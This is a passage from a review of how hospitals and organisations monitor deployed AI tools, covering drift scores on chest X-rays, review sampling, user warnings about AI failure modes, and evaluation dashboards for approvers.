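- **Random review of unflagged cases.** This estimates how many problems the system misses. The reviewers should not see its verdict, which might sway them.
- **Separate samples of high-risk cases.** For the CT tool, these might be scans with small bright spots.
- **A fixed set of reference cases.** Running the system on them again can reveal a change in the system itself, for instance after an update. It cannot reveal a change in the patients or the scanners.

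Random review takes a lot of work when errors are rare. Suppose the tool missed seven bleeds among the 1,054 scans it left unflagged in the running example. A random sample of 50 scans would have only a 29% chance of including any of them, and the hospital would need to review about 370 to have a 95% chance. Reviewing high-risk scans finds errors with less effort but cannot give the overall error rate, so the hospital should report results from random and high-risk samples separately.

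### Monitoring before the diagnoses arrive

Most of these checks need confirmed diagnoses, which are often delayed, expensive or unavailable. Dolin and colleagues therefore separate testing for changes in the incoming data from testing for a drop in performance larger than a hospital has decided to tolerate. The hospital can run the first test immediately, without diagnoses, but the second requires them. Dolin and colleagues also suggest research into methods that need fewer diagnoses, such as choosing the most informative cases for experts to label.

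*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the first test could substitute for the second during the COVID-19 period. The researchers used all 90,581 chest X-ray studies that Massachusetts General Hospital took between July 2019 and June 2021. They used the first three months of data to train a model to detect nine findings, and the next three as a baseline. From January 2020 on, they computed a drift score over a 30-day window that moved forward one day at a time. The score measures how far the image details, the appearance of the images and the model's outputs differ from the baseline, and it needs no new diagnoses.

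The score held steady for about two months, rose rapidly in mid-March 2020 and never returned to its earlier level. The model's performance changed much less uniformly. Merkow and colleagues measured how often it stayed within its normal range (three standard deviations either side of the baseline average) when the drift score was below or above an alarm level of 10:

| Finding | Drift score below 10 | Drift score 10 or above |
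| --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 100% | 100% |

Performance outside the normal range could also be better than usual. Detection of enlarged hearts became much worse, but detection of lung opacity improved from May 2020. Merkow and colleagues conclude that a high score is a sensitive but not specific sign of a change in performance. A high score would give a safety officer good reason to have experts check a sample of recent cases, but hardly enough reason to suspend the tool.

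Monitoring took time to detect even this abrupt change. Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March and, judging by the false-negative counts, the score crossed the alarm level about 27 days later. The delay came partly from the 30-day periods, which at first contained mostly scans from before the emergency. Scores based on shorter periods would react sooner but vary more by chance.

This test used past data rather than live monitoring, and a language model extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. It also covered only one hospital and one very large change, the pandemic. Nearly all the high scores came after the pandemic began, so the table can't show how the score would change after something ordinary, such as a new scanner.

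### What hospitals should watch, and how many tools have a plan

Under Gaube and colleagues' template for the head CT tool, senior radiologists and safety teams should also track patterns in false positives and false negatives, near misses, requests for IT support, changes in scanning protocols, the tool's processing time and radiologists' reporting time. These are in addition to the alert rates, overrides, incident reports and software updates mentioned earlier.

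A sudden shift in performance or a system update should trigger a review in addition to the regular weekly or monthly ones. The regular interval depends on the application, and in the template for automated insulin pumps, for example, it is quarterly. Slow processing is a useful signal because it can be measured without a diagnosis, and it may explain why radiologists have stopped waiting for the tool's result.

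Reviewers using the template are meant to distinguish random variation from real drift, but neither the template nor the AI Act's monitoring duties set a numerical threshold, which a control chart could supply. The template also includes warnings that incomplete logs or too much aggregation can hide clinically important errors, and that staff may come to accept a problem as normal. Gaube and colleagues tested whether people could apply the template to different fields. They did not test whether hospitals that follow it find faults sooner.

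Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. No newer figure seems to be available, and this one may be out of date because many tools have been authorised recently. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations up to June 2026, 60.5% of them since January 2023. A hospital can also monitor a tool whose maker has no plan. However, many organisations, according to Merkow and colleagues, rely on users to report problems, which will not work for a change that no individual user can see.

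### Telling users where an AI tends to fail

Aggregate figures may also help the radiologist, if someone turns them into a warning she can use on a single scan. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings with 225 people online. Participants classified satellite images, identified birds or spotted fake hotel reviews. They worked alone, with a simulated AI's answers, or with those answers and descriptions of where the AI tends to fail.

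Everyone who had the AI's help was told that it was 90% accurate. It was actually right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of one group of five difficult items and 20% of another. For the difficult items, people in the third condition also saw a message such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone. They did not do better on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate. On any of the three tasks, they did not do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without descriptions. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

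The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw the AI's wrong answers without descriptions did worse than people working alone, and the descriptions removed that disadvantage. On the reviews, the descriptions did not help with the difficult items. This is surprising because each review was either genuine or fake, so always choosing the opposite of an AI that was right 20% of the time would have given the right answer 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to override it.

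Most of the improvement on reviews came from people following the AI more often on items without a warning. That was sensible in this study because the researchers had put a warning on every kind of item the AI was bad at, but a hospital can warn only about failures it has already found. A radiologist used to warnings about small bright spots might take the absence of a warning as reassurance, even when scanner B has just developed a new fault.

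The warning also has to be applied to the right cases. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught people to recognise questions that a language model tends to answer wrongly. They became better at predicting its errors in ten exam subjects but worse in four. The declines apparently occurred because some questions had been matched to descriptions that did not clearly apply. For the CT tool, "scans from scanner B" would be a safer category than "unusual scans" because it is clearer which scans belong to it.

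### Showing overall accuracy or a performance record

A single accuracy figure is simpler but doesn't show which cases to doubt. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust in its predictions about speed dating. But a stated figure does not ensure good decisions. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants in Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzle experiment had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet their own accuracy was 49.8%. If the AI was about 76% accurate on these puzzles, they would have done much better by copying its answers.

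A display of past performance might be more persuasive than a single number. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six aids for decisions about meals for people with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions alone, then again with the AI's advice, and a third time with one of the aids. One aid charted the AI's record on the task next to the participant's own.

Participants' use of the AI's advice left plenty of room for improvement. They gave up a correct answer 46% of the time after seeing wrong advice, and corrected a wrong answer only 42% of the time after seeing correct advice. But the performance chart did not measurably improve how well their reliance matched the quality of the advice, and its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.092), although the paper's abstract lists it among the aids that significantly improved accuracy.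 Only 18 people used the chart, so a useful effect remains possible.

The chart may have failed because it described the whole task, while participants had to judge one meal. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions were more relevant to the decision participants had to make, which could explain why they helped with the woodpeckers.

### Dashboards for managers and reviewers

A safety officer's decisions do concern the whole task, so a dashboard ought to suit her better. The closest test of one comes from a bank. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe a dashboard that BNP Paribas built for staff who approve the use of language models. It shows benchmark results under headings such as privacy and toxicity. Ten people answered six factual questions from raw result files and then six similar ones with the dashboard:

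| | Raw files | Dashboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 27 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Count the results in each quality band | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Rank a requirement by weakness | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Count how much the tests covered | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

People answered more questions correctly with the dashboard, and the typical time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, though the drop in time could be chance. They got worse at counting coverage. This could also be chance, but a plausible cause is that the dashboard groups tests that the raw files list line by line. An approver who doesn't notice that half the tests are missing may trust a good score too much.

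The comparison has other weaknesses. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may have helped them with the dashboard. Most people received the same set of questions in each stage. Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, but the intended users work mainly in management, risk and compliance.

The dashboard also has an overall gauge, which shows an average that can hide a weakness. One model scored 58.9 out of 100, in the middle band, although it scored only 0.25 out of 1 for resisting cyberattacks, in the lowest band. A perfect robustness score, which came from a substitute test, helped raise the average. Both facts appear elsewhere on the screen, but Quériaux and colleagues point out that someone who reads only the gauge would miss them.

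In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), 21 people explored a dashboard about AI risks and then answered a questionnaire. They generally reported understanding the basic scores but were less sure how the weights affected the rankings. This uncertainty matters for anyone who uses such rankings to choose a supplier, because different weights can change which supplier ranks first.

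Neither study tested whether people made better decisions. No published experiment seems to compare dashboards by the quality of the decisions that managers, safety committees or regulators make with them. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) says that research on visual displays of AI has mostly tried to increase trust, and that using such displays to counter overreliance is "largely unexplored". It also describes a medical system with a gallery of similar patients. The people who helped build the system liked the gallery, but the wider audience did not use it.

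In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), mental health professionals, engineers, safety testers and policy experts analysed data with a risk dashboard, so it should be possible to find suitable participants for a test of decisions. The test could give safety committees several months of past figures, one month at a time, and ask them whether to continue, investigate or suspend a tool. Some committees would see a plain table and others a control chart with confirmed errors listed separately. The researchers could then score the committees as statisticians score charts, by how long they took to respond to a real change and how often they suspended a tool that was working. Merkow and colleagues' X-rays would make a good case if the researchers removed the dates, because seeing "March 2020" would let participants guess the answer.
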